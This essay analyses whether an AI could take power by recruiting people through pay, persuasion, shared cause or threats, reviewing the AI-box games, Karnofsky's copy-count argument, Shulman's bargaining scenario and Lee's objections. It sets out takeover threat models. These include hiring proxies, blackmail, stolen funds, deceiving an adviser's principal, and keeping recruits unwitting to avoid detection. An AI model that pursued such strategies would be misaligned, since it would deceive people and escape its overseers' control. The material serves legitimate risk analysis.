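# Could an AI gain power by recruiting people, without superhuman social skill?

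## Why the argument for AI catastrophe seems to need superhuman social skill

Some researchers fear an AI takeover, in which an advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or a group of them, gains decisive power over human society against the will of most people. The case for expecting one has many steps, and people dispute nearly all of them. One step concerns the human help an AI would need. An AI is software, and people largely control buildings, power stations, armies and courts. An AI that set out to take power would therefore need some people to act for it and others not to act against it. A common explanation of how it would achieve this has been that a sufficiently advanced AI would persuade people better than any human ever has.

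In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales outlines the earlier steps in the argument. Developers may build AI systems that choose their actions to promote some goal, either on purpose, because such systems are useful, or because training happens to produce them. In this literature, power means roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents achieve many kinds of objectives, such as money or control of computing or energy. A system with almost any goal therefore has a reason to acquire power, and it may not stop early, since more money usually serves a goal better than less. Ensuring that a system's goals leave room for human welfare is an unsolved technical problem. The result could be an AI whose aims conflict with those of people, who want the same resources and may want to switch it off.

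Bales, a philosopher, thinks this reasoning is far from decisive, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. The three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award disagree with one another about the existential threat from AI. Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

Even if an AI did have such aims, it would run on servers that people own and can unplug. Hacking and robots might help it, and most takeover stories include a little of both, but it would still need someone to rent the building, sign for the delivery or decide not to cut the power.

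### Superpowers and sealed boxes

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known list of what an AI would need to gain power. It names six "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and producing economic value. Social manipulation would let the AI recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, and sway states and organisations. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter used by an online reading group, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, a standard far beyond even a gifted con artist or a great orator.

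Bostrom's argument does not depend entirely on social skill. An AI that was good enough at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. His list also includes economic productivity, because an AI could spend its earnings on influence and services, so the book already covers hiring people as part of economics.

The idea of a machine that can talk anyone into anything probably owes more to a handful of chat sessions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began in 2002. People had been telling him that a dangerous AI would be harmless in a "box", meaning sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky replied that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks both faster and better than a human, would persuade its keeper to let it out. When they said that nothing it said could persuade them, he offered to play the AI himself. The other person played the gatekeeper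 and could be as determined to refuse as they liked, but had to keep talking for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper for holding out, $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players had agreed to reveal only the outcome, so nobody else knows what he said.

The persuader in the games was human, so they are odd evidence of what a superhuman persuader could do, though many readers came away impressed by that. At most, they show that an ordinary person can sometimes persuade a forewarned opponent. Even that is uncertain, because Yudkowsky himself calls the results anecdotal, and a gatekeeper who gave in lost only a few dollars and released no real AI. After people began to offer stakes in the thousands of dollars, he played three more games, winning one and losing two. One gatekeeper who had let him out still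 favoured boxing afterwards, and took the two losses as a sign that Yudkowsky had no persuasive superpower.

The game's rules matter more here than its results. Yudkowsky wrote them down after the second game, and they forbid the AI player from offering real money, getting anyone else to offer it, or hiring people to threaten the gatekeeper. Tricking the gatekeeper does not count as a win. One gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and may not consult real friends during the game. Yudkowsky chose these restrictions to match his "very strong claim" that a transhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal. He knew that a real AI might have an easier task. If security were lax enough, he remarked, it could escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", but his game was simulating a different question.

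It may well take more than human ability to convert one particular person who has sworn to refuse, if the persuader can't use money, threats or trickery, or choose whom to approach. Ordinary recruiters seldom face this task, since most can move on to the next candidate.

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the idea of a sealed box "rather quaint", because AI companies now make every effort to connect their systems to the internet and to sell products that read their users' email. It says the main point of the old argument was that an AI that can affect the world enough to be useful can affect it enough to be dangerous, and one way it can affect the world is through people. The argument is commonly read as a claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate even the most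 paranoid guard, which the supplement considers likely but not the main point.

The argument was still associated with superhuman persuasion, which gave doubters an easy step to reject. In the 2014 discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant could not imagine what social manipulation at the level of a superpower would look like, and doubted that such methods scale that far, given how little the Soviet Union had achieved with them. The summary includes a broader objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that Bostrom assumed a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Anyone who suspects that the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of persuasion can accept every earlier step and still reject the conclusion.

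Some writers deliberately set a high bar. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes that people concerned with existential risk should focus on "strategically superhuman" agents, which outperform the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Persuasion and manipulation are among the skills it lists. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets a lower bar, but one still slightly above human level.

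### The substitute

The proposed alternative to superhuman persuasion is that an AI with ordinary human social skill could gain power as people always have, by paying others, persuading them or enlisting them in a cause.

Someone in the 2014 reading group had already suggested that plenty of money and a human level of skill at social manipulation would probably be enough to get human AI researchers to help an AI improve itself. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, and Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the subject, have since argued for fuller versions of this idea. Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, relies mainly on how many AIs there could be and how much they could own.

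Karnofsky also defines the AI in question as one that has no body but can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. This report calls such an AI "human-level" if each copy can do no more than a capable person could. This condition limits the skill of each copy but not the number of copies, so a human-level AI with ordinary social skill may still reach a great many people by holding many conversations at once.

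A recruit is a person who acts for an AI, whether for pay, from persuasion or belief, or under threat. Witting recruits know that they serve an AI's aims, and unwitting recruits do not. The distinction can blur, as in an example from the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. A woman called Alice is the only person allowed to talk to an AI, and she follows its instructions to build technology that no human could design. She knows where the instructions come from but does not understand everything her actions accomplish, so the AI can in effect act physically through her. If its aims differ from the ones she believes she is serving, Alice is an unwitting recruit.

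*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a scenario in which an AI picks a politician, or more realistically a "portfolio of human proxies" (people or groups through whom it exercises power), and helps them take over a country. To an outsider, this would look like one group of humans defeating another. It would count as an AI takeover only if the winners were doing the AI's bidding, and even people in the winning group might find that hard to establish.

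The three main channels of recruitment are pay, persuasion and shared belief. Pay requires the least of the recruit, who need not care about the AI's purposes or know that an AI is involved. Persuasion gives people reasons, true or false, to do a particular thing. With shared belief, the recruit thinks the cause is right and may go on serving it with nobody paying or checking. Karnofsky instead lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and "genuine promises" that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. Threats are a fourth channel, but they give the recruit a continuing reason to go to the police. A promise of good treatment later is closer to pay, except that the recruit has to help first and judge whether the AIs will keep their promise.

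How an AI recruits people doesn't determine how much they know. A courier who takes an AI's money may know exactly who they are working for or have no idea. Someone who joins because they believe in the cause can also be unaware that they are serving an AI, if the cause appears to have human leaders.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion about this argument comes from treating three claims as one: that an AI can get some people to do some things, that it can get enough of the right people to do the things that matter, and that this gives it lasting power.

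By late 2026, AIs can clearly get some people to do some things. Companies sell AI models as agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own, and these agents send messages and make purchases through accounts their users connect. When an agent orders a product, the person who packs the parcel does so because an AI ordered it. The agent is usually running an errand for its user and has no project of its own. Still, the tools for asking and paying people exist, and developers are not trying to keep AIs from using them.

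Whether an AI could recruit enough of the right people is much harder to assess, because who the right people are depends on how humans have arranged things. A night janitor is enough if security is lax, but under tight security an AI might need several people with real authority, who have more to lose and more reason to be suspicious. In Karnofsky's scenario, the useful recruits are those who can give AIs somewhere to operate that other people cannot easily shut down, and a large number of people willing to run small errands is no substitute. Other people would also react while the AI was recruiting. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* considers the objection that a society, unlike a computer, pushes back rather than being fine one minute and hacked the next. It replies that some historical figures overcame this resistance, so an AI could too. That is a reasonable reply, but it covers only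 people who succeeded and leaves open how many tried.

Whether an AI's power would last is a separate question. Bales's main point is that writers on takeover have worked hard to show that AIs might acquire a great deal of power, but have seldom asked whether humans would lose theirs as a result. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. In domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and social ties. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses its influence over where civilisation goes. An AI with money and a loyal following might dominate many people without making the other two more likely. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of loss would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting such power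 is speculative.

The historical comparison has the same problem. One can object that Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte never fully took over, because they worked within a political economy and other people constrained them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* considers this a weak objection, given how much power the three men had. That is fair as a point about how dangerous they were, but under Bales's definition, even a world run on the whims of one human dictator doesn't count as disenfranchisement, because a human would still be deciding. An AI that governs through recruits depends on them, and as long as it does, some humans still influence events. To complete a takeover in Bales's strongest sense, it would have to become able to do without them.

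## The case that recruited people would be enough

People who think recruits would be enough mostly accept that an AI would eventually have to stop depending on them. In their accounts, an AI needs human help while it can think and talk but can't yet run factories and power stations by itself. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the order of events in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. An AI would first get individuals to act for it, perhaps by paying them or blackmailing them with stolen secrets. It would later gain control of the computers that run infrastructure, and finally get its own robots. As evidence that software can raise the money to pay people, the book cites an AI persona, a consistent character that a language model plays, whose followers on X gave it cryptocurrency.

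*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* similarly argues that the power of a twentieth-century dictator, who could order his subjects to build whatever the military needed, would be enough for an AI that plans to discard its "biological bootloader". The phrase refers to humanity, by analogy with the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

Nobody knows how many people an AI would need to do the work it couldn't do itself. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* treats this as a forecasting question about how many humans a given population of AIs needs and how specialised they must be. One speaker there expects full self-sufficiency, down to mining quartz and etching silicon into chips, to come fairly late. If so, an AI could need the workers of whole industries for years. An AI that controlled a government or a large company through a few people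 at the top might gain the use of those industries too, but one whose recruits were private individuals would have to depend on an economy that other people ran.

### A population of ordinary minds

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky asks whether AIs would win if they tried to take power, leaving aside why they might want it. He expects many readers to already believe that an AI with Bostrom's superpowers would win. For other readers, he compares AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. He thinks this ought to worry people even though the attackers would have only human abilities.

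Karnofsky works out his population figure in a footnote, using estimates adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training (developing) a large AI model takes far more computation than running it afterwards, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will have the hardware to run a great many copies. He assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy then needs 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to fit more copies onto it, which might take their number into the billions.

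Karnofsky picked these inputs in 2022 for an AI arriving around 2036, and he calls the example simplified. Still, the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. If each copy took a hundred times more computation to run, there would be about three million copies, more than the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces combined.

All these copies would run in buildings that somebody else owned. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could change this by recruiting people through deception, threats or "genuine promises". The recruits could rent servers and buy property for the AIs, using money that the AIs had helped them make. Legally, everything would belong to the recruits. They would provide a legal identity and a physical address while the AIs did most of the work, so the scheme may need only a few people, and they wouldn't have to be especially capable. Karnofsky thinks a fairly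 modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs.

Karnofsky went further in an interview the following year, saying he believes one can make the entire case for extreme concern "assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human" (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, regretted that people raising the alarm, himself included, had put so much weight on superintelligence. He said many listeners stop following the argument at that point, and hardly anyone had offered them the version that relies on sheer numbers.

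Karnofsky compares the AIs to unusually capable humans, though. In the interview they are "as capable as the most capable humans", and in the post they may have the skills of unusually well-paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders. Much of the money in his scenario comes from those skills. Several hundred million AIs with the skills of competent office workers would presumably also earn a great deal, but they would drive down the price of office work.

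A bigger difficulty is that the copies have to be on the same side. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to picture the world these AIs would enter. It tentatively concludes that the idea of hundreds of millions of AIs, nominally doing research, turning on their employer leaves out the geopolitics of the time and how messy events would probably be. Karnofsky considers the objection that rival companies and governments would have AIs too. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs share aims that humans don't and are willing to coordinate, because what matters then is the total number and resources of AIs against those of humans. That is true, but the argument depends on both conditions. In the 2023 interview he also describes a good outcome in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and hold them in check, much as law-abiding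 people do with criminals today.

### Bargaining with people who have their own quarrels

Shulman focuses less on the size of the AI population and more on politics. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he looks at how human power politics works and asks how much leverage an AI would have if it did "at least as well as effective human politicians". He regards that as a lower bound. Patel suggested that trying to describe how an AI would gain power might be pointless, because someone who is about to lose to a chess program can't say which moves will beat them. Shulman replied that one can still say what kinds of advantage strong players build up, and that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be hard to sketch roughly how it might happen.

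This lower bound is fairly demanding, since most people who try politics never become effective at it, but some people do reach it. Patel's example was Lyndon Johnson, who for decades persuaded conservative southerners that he was their ally and that their cause depended on making him president. In office he did the opposite of what they had expected. His backers were shrewd, but they resembled unwitting recruits in that they funded and promoted a man whose aims they had misread. An AI would start without many of Johnson's advantages, including a seat in Congress and years of personal acquaintance with the people he was misleading.

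Hiring people plays only a small part in Shulman's case. He thinks an AI could steal money and use it to pay people it had contacted online. When Patel objected that the financial system has many delays and many steps that require a physical person, Shulman agreed that nobody builds a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. He thinks stolen money would allow some limited, quiet actions, but he expects larger gains from bargaining.

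Shulman suggests that an AI could partner with states that have fallen behind in AI. Once it controlled its own servers, it could offer such a state advanced technology in exchange for workers and physical infrastructure that the AI would control. Each side would have trouble trusting the other, but the AI could ease the problem by handing over something whose benefits the state could check at once. Patel said he hoped no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered, "One might hope that," then described pressures that might lead a government to accept anyway, such as the fear that a rival would take the offer.

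Shulman thinks it plausible that "much of the work of subjugating humanity is done by human factions", each pursuing its own interests. He compares them to the local allies who made up most of the force that overthrew the Aztecs. These factions would only have to want to beat somebody else and think the AI could help. They wouldn't need to like the AI or be deceived about whom they were dealing with. A faction in the middle of a struggle also has its own reasons to try hard, unlike a hired courier who doesn't believe in the job, and for a while its effort would serve the AI. Shulman adds that an AI able to make its allies stronger would need fewer of them.

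None of this requires persuading the public. When Patel brought up the propaganda that a superhuman chatbot might produce, Shulman replied that "there's a lot of resistance to persuasion" and counted propaganda as one of several tools that might tip the balance.

### Bosses and advisers

An AI may not have to approach anyone if people already take instructions from it. *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) is a short piece for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. Eisenpress expects that companies will have to appoint AI managers or lose to competitors that do, and that political parties will face the same choice over strategy and candidates. He thinks an AI could make a better chief executive or politician than a human "without being strictly 'smarter'", because it can duplicate itself, run constantly and decide faster. The employees of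 such a company would carry out the AI's plans because that was their job, without having been recruited in any ordinary sense. But Eisenpress says little about why the owners couldn't dismiss an AI manager as they would a human one, so he explains how an AI might come to give orders better than how it would keep its position against the owners' wishes.

Advisers have less formal power but may be harder to get rid of. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay from early 2026, argues that people wrongly picture persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. Its example is a politician who relies on advice from an AI that has usually been right. When the politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI claims, falsely, that a trusted colleague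 is working against the politician. The politician has no particular reason to check, because the claim looks like the AI's earlier good advice and seems to be confirmed by reports and staff opinions, which come partly from the same AI.

The essay claims only that AIs could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, such as the colleague's disloyalty, and doubts that they could persuade anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. It cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found that AIs match humans at persuasion, though it warns that researchers may have published positive results more readily. The example doesn't require eloquence. A human chief of staff with the same record could probably do the same harm to a colleague, but couldn't advise the politician, the staff and the voters all at once.

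However, the trust in the story comes from the AI's abilities. The essay is about AIs that outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. An adviser only as good as a capable human would have a weaker record and face more second opinions.

### Volume in place of skill

In most of these stories the AI deals with a particular person or government, and a refusal is costly. A recruiter who can simply try somebody else is in a much easier position, because what counts then is the total:

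recruits = people approached × share who agree

If 1 person in 10,000 agrees, an AI that approaches a million people gets 100 recruits. To get 200, it can become persuasive enough to win over 2 people in 10,000, or it can approach two million people without becoming more persuasive. An AI that won over 1 person in 100 would need only 10,000 conversations to get 100 recruits, which is a large saving if conversations are expensive.

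A million conversations would be too many for one human recruiter. At ten minutes each, they would take about 167,000 hours, or some 83 years of full-time work. A thousand copies of an AI, running day and night, could finish them in a week, and the developer Karnofsky describes could run several hundred million copies. If only one conversation in 10,000 succeeded, a human would recruit about one person a year, while the thousand copies could recruit about 100 people in that week.

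The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the real share must vary enormously with what the AI asks people to do and what it offers them. Offering money raises that share without any improvement in skill. In *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant concludes from an experiment that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion, since they work without convincing anyone that the act is good. The participant takes this as a sign that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion. It seems to me a better argument that a persuader with something to offer can succeed with ordinary skill.

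The multiplication also treats everyone approached as equally likely to agree. The most likely candidates would run out, so the second million people would probably yield fewer recruits than the first. The calculation fails when only a few particular people will do. If a plan needs one of 50 particular officials, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing, the chance of getting even one is about 0.5 per cent. To make it an even bet, the AI would have to raise each official's chance to about 1.4 per cent, nearly 140 times higher, which would take skill or a very good offer. Running more copies of the AI can bring in plenty of interchangeable helpers, but it doesn't help here, because there are no other officials to approach and someone who has already refused is likely to be warier the second time.

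A reader commenting on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that an AI could persuade a charismatic person to help it. Its persuasion would then be as good as that of the best human it had recruited. Another reader imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, that brings together talented people who are unhappy with the way things are. They would do most of the planning, and the AI would mainly help because they all trusted it. The reader thinks five capable people who could cooperate in this way would be formidable. But talented people have their own plans, so it would be hard to tell whether the AI was using them or they were using it.

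In response to the objection that Lenin and Hitler were lucky to live when they did, the essay argues that an AI could back many would-be rulers and give more support to those who made progress. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of taking power, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63 per cent with 100 of them and 95 per cent with 300. A human with the same ambition has only one career in which to try. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him an opportunity, and according to the essay, there is no reason an AI couldn't wait as well.

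The 1 in 100 figure is also invented, and the essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. If each proxy's chance were one in a million, a hundred proxies would give the AI about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Their chances also wouldn't be independent, because proxies in the same country would compete for the same offices, and exposing one would cast suspicion on the rest.

Approaching more people, rather than persuading them better, also increases the number who refuse and know that somebody tried to recruit them. The first million approaches yield 100 recruits and leave 999,900 such people. Doubling the approaches doubles that number, while doubling the success rate reduces it by 100.

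### The same cases at human level

In each version of the argument, the AI has some advantage besides its recruits, and in several it has abilities beyond those of any human. The table shows what each version relies on, and what remains of it if no copy of the AI can do more than a capable person at a computer.

| Case | What people do for the AI | What else the case relies on | What remains at human level |
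|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | Hold property and servers | Many copies that act together, and the money they earn | Nearly all of it, if the copies exist and agree |
| Shulman, interviewed by Patel | Supply workers and infrastructure, and fight one another | Technology to trade, control of computers, threats, superhuman bargaining | Bargaining by an able politician with less to offer |
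| Yudkowsky and Soares, summarised by AI Frontiers | Act in the physical world at the start | Copies, speed and, in the main argument, superhuman intelligence | Paid or blackmailed helpers, with many copies to direct them |
| *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* | Take over a country as proxies | A superintelligence to choose and guide them | Backing many people, with ordinary judgement about which |
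| Eisenpress | Carry out the decisions of AI managers and politicians | Copies, speed and competition between firms | Authority for as long as owners and voters allow it |

Shulman takes effective human politicians as his lower bound for the AI's social skill, but he later assumes more. By the time the factions are doing the AI's work for it, the AI is manoeuvring among them "with superhuman skill", and elsewhere he imagines a negotiator far better than the best in the world. The scenario in Patel's interview also starts after AIs have gained control of the computers that people use to supervise them. Shulman thinks that if such AIs were patient, people would go on building robots and industry that the AIs could later take over, and the AIs would have little need to recruit anyone. Bargaining with factions matters mainly in scenarios where the AIs move early. But the factions' incentives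 don't depend on the AI's brilliance, so a merely competent negotiator could exploit them if it had something the factions wanted.

According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the story that fills the second part of their book that even an AI equal to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, because it could think faster and without breaks, and could copy itself almost instantly, while a human adult takes some 20 years to produce. But Sable, the AI in the story, is well beyond that level. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes the relevant pages in a list of its changes. Sable runs on 200,000 processors at once, "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", and in sixteen hours does thinking that would take a human at least fourteen thousand years. Soares's summary of the argument to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in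 *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) also concerns AIs "that are smarter than us, that think faster than us", although he says the argument doesn't depend on their improving themselves. AI in Context's video is closer to the human-level case than the original story, because it replaces Sable's single mind with many separate copies that reason in words, as current models do.

An AI's social skill may also lag behind its other abilities. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guessed that superhuman mathematics would come long before superhuman persuasion, reasoning that evolution has long selected for persuasion in humans but very little for mathematics. If so, an AI with ordinary social skill could have extraordinary abilities in other areas, which would make Shulman's scenario of an AI offering technology to a lagging state quite realistic. The AI would need no special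 charm if it had inventions the state couldn't get anywhere else.

If the AI is strictly limited to human ability, a single copy has no such inventions. It is a remote worker without a bank account, and a government has little reason to bargain with it. But hundreds of millions of copies could do a great deal of research together, and so might produce something worth trading. They could also hold the million conversations needed to find the couriers, and earn the money to pay them. Under this limit, then, the case depends almost entirely on the number of copies and their willingness to act together.

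If an AI didn't already have many copies, it might get them through the people it recruits. Karnofsky considers a world that deliberately limits human-level AI to a tiny share of its computing power. He thinks a single AI there might still recruit a few people who would make money with its help and end up running a great many copies. The AI would need these people before it had the copies, so the first recruits would be joining an AI that could offer them very little except a promise.

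## The case that recruits are a poor substitute

An AI that can offer recruits only a promise needs their help while it is weak but would reward them only once it was strong. By then it would have what it wanted from them and little obvious reason to keep its promise. Economists and political scientists call this a problem of credible commitment. A commitment is credible if the other side has reason to believe it, usually because whoever made it will still need to keep it when it comes due.

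Neither an AI acting behind its developer's back nor the people it recruits could go to court to enforce a deal between them. A human plotter who promises ministries to his supporters can't use the courts either, but he will still need soldiers, officials and taxpayers after he wins, which gives his supporters some hold over him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect advanced AI to remove that hold, because a new ruler could replace "all humans, including their closest allies" with loyal AI systems. They are writing about human rulers, but an AI that planned to do without people altogether would have even less use for its old helpers, and a recruit capable enough to be useful could probably foresee this.

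Some people might accept anyway. Someone who sees a 1 per cent chance that the AI will win and then pay them $10 million might value the promise at $100,000, which is a lot for a task like renting a server. Rewarding a few helpers would also cost a victorious AI almost nothing, so even a slight inclination to honesty might be enough to make it keep its promise. But the recruit can't check whether the AI has that inclination, and the offer looks much worse if accepting it could lead to prison, or to a world where the AI treats everyone badly, including its helpers.

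An AI could instead pay in advance, as Shulman's AI does when it bargains with a lagging state. The recruit then doesn't have to trust the AI to pay later, but could take the money and disappear. Paying in instalments limits how much either side can lose at once, but it suits a long series of small jobs better than a single decisive act, such as an officer's refusal to obey an order. It also requires money, which an AI may not have at the very beginning.

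### Who takes the money

Like any employer, an AI that can pay faces the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people to pursue your aims when theirs differ and you can't see everything they do. The problem starts before anyone is hired. An odd but well-paid offer from a stranger will appeal to people who badly need money, people who don't ask questions and people who intend to take the money and do nothing. Careful people with good jobs will mostly ignore it. So if 100 people out of a million agree to help, they are not a random 100, and they may be among the least reliable. This is a serious problem when the job is looking after property, though it hardly matters for delivering a parcel.

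The recruits in Karnofsky's Cold Takes post are useful because they legally own the AIs' property, but ownership also makes it easy for them to cheat. Suppose a recruit holds equipment worth $1 million and expects the arrangement to last five years. The recruit does better by selling the equipment right away and leaving, unless the AI pays more than $200,000 a year. The AI can't report the theft without explaining whose equipment it was.

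An AI would have some advantages over a human boss. With enough copies, it could assign one to supervise each recruit full-time, reading every message and checking every receipt. It could also divide the property among more people, so that each had less to steal, and it might accept some losses, as shops do. Companies, armies and criminal gangs all operate with people who are partly unreliable.

Supervision works less well when the worker knows things the supervisor doesn't. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, raised this in his debate with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk. He imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook. An AI that depended on such people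 would have trouble telling an honest mistake from sabotage. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that a generally capable AI could work out much of the rest by trial and error. She may well be right in the long run, but the AI would need access to the machines, and the people who run them would have to let it experiment.

Lee also doubts that people would accept very close supervision. Cotra had asked about a population of AIs that relied on a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and earpieces and did what the AIs told them. Lee thought something like this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though with tens of millions of people rather than a thousand. He didn't think people would accept this, and he hoped they wouldn't. His doubt is more convincing about a whole society living this way than about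 people doing it as a job. One of his readers pointed out that some warehouse workers already spend their shifts packing whatever the software tells them to.

### One informer may be enough

Lee's main objection to Karnofsky is that an AI could not build an army in secret. In a discussion with readers of Understanding AI, he supposed that an AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wanted to build an army that could defeat everybody else. In most developed countries it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would have to hire skilled people, who would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. A factory on a deserted island would first need a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Many small workshops might produce small arms, but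 not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee concluded that anyone other than a state who tried this would "get noticed and stopped".

Davidson and colleagues agree that anyone who tried to raise a private army today would fail in this way. But Lee chose an especially demanding project. Karnofsky's recruits start by renting servers and buying buildings, which is legal and gives nobody much reason to investigate.

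Whether a smaller conspiracy would stay secret depends on how many people know about it. If each witting recruit reports the AI with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n recruits reports it is:

chance of no report = (1 − p)^n

| Chance that each recruit reports | 10 recruits | 100 recruits | 300 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
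| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |

Nobody knows the value of p. It would be higher for a frightening crime than for a slightly suspicious job, and would rise with time. If each recruit has a 1 per cent chance of reporting each month, ten recruits have 360 chances to report over three years, and the chance that nobody does is under 3 per cent. Recruits also wouldn't decide independently. One alarming event could send many of them to the police in the same week, while fear of prosecution could keep all of them quiet.

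The people who refuse may be a bigger problem. If only one in 10,000 of the almost one million people who turned the AI down in the earlier example went to the police, there would be about 100 reports. The police might dismiss one strange story about a computer program offering money, but 100 similar ones would be harder to dismiss.

These arguments assume that people know what they are refusing or joining. Unwitting recruits have little to report, because they think they have an ordinary job with an ordinary employer. Two of Lee's readers replied along these lines. One pointed out that a person can already earn money remotely and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. The other, who had brought up the warehouses, argued that an AI could take over systems that people already trust and take instructions from, so it wouldn't need loyal co-conspirators. Lee found the examples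 interesting but had trouble seeing how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to control of the world.

His later essay, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), suggests why unwitting help might not be enough. Lee argues that even if an AI had an excellent design for a new machine, people would have to spend years building and testing prototypes, and they won't want to help "unless they understand what they're being asked to do and why". If so, keeping recruits ignorant is safer for the AI but makes them less useful.

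Lee probably overstates this. Most workers at the Manhattan Project's uranium plants in Tennessee didn't know they were helping to make an atomic bomb. But they were working for their own government in wartime, and the scientists who directed the project knew what it was for. An AI could perhaps replace the scientists if it was good enough at physics and engineering, but it would still need somebody who could explain to people living nearby why such a large factory was there.

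An AI could also recruit openly. If a company employs an AI manager, or if people choose to give money to an AI they like, there may be no crime to report. An open recruiter can approach as many people as it likes, because it doesn't matter if they tell others about it. But the government can also see the recruitment, and can change the law to stop it. Open recruitment could bring an AI a lot of money and many supporters, but at some point a takeover requires something that most people would try to prevent, and anyone who knowingly helps with that step has something to report.

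### When only certain people will do

The earlier calculations showed that approaching more people helps to find someone willing, but not to recruit a particular person. A general, a minister or the manager of a large data centre already has money and status, and would lose both if caught. Their colleagues might notice a change in their behaviour, and some have security officers whose job is to notice it. An offer that persuades one in 10,000 applicants for courier work is unlikely to interest them. A recruiter would have to learn what each of them wanted or feared, and earn their trust over months. This takes social skill, and an AI with only ordinary skill would fail at it about as often as people do.

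Sometimes the AI would need a whole organisation. Lee's essay draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because economic knowledge is scattered among many people. Lee thinks the same is true of the knowledge an AI would need. Armies and defence contractors know how to manufacture weapons, and he doesn't expect them to share this with "a rogue AI looking to build a robot army". He also expects AI to level off at around human ability on many tasks. Karnofsky's argument assumes no more than human ability, so a plateau there wouldn't undermine it. But it doesn't readily account for the point about knowledge, because several hundred million copies of a capable office worker still wouldn't know what is in a contractor's private files.

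The AI may not need to choose its target in advance, though. Many countries have data centres, and a plan that fails with one data centre manager might work with another. If 5,000 managers would do equally well, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 39 per cent. Needing a particular person is therefore less of a limit than it first appears, because often anyone with a certain kind of job would do.

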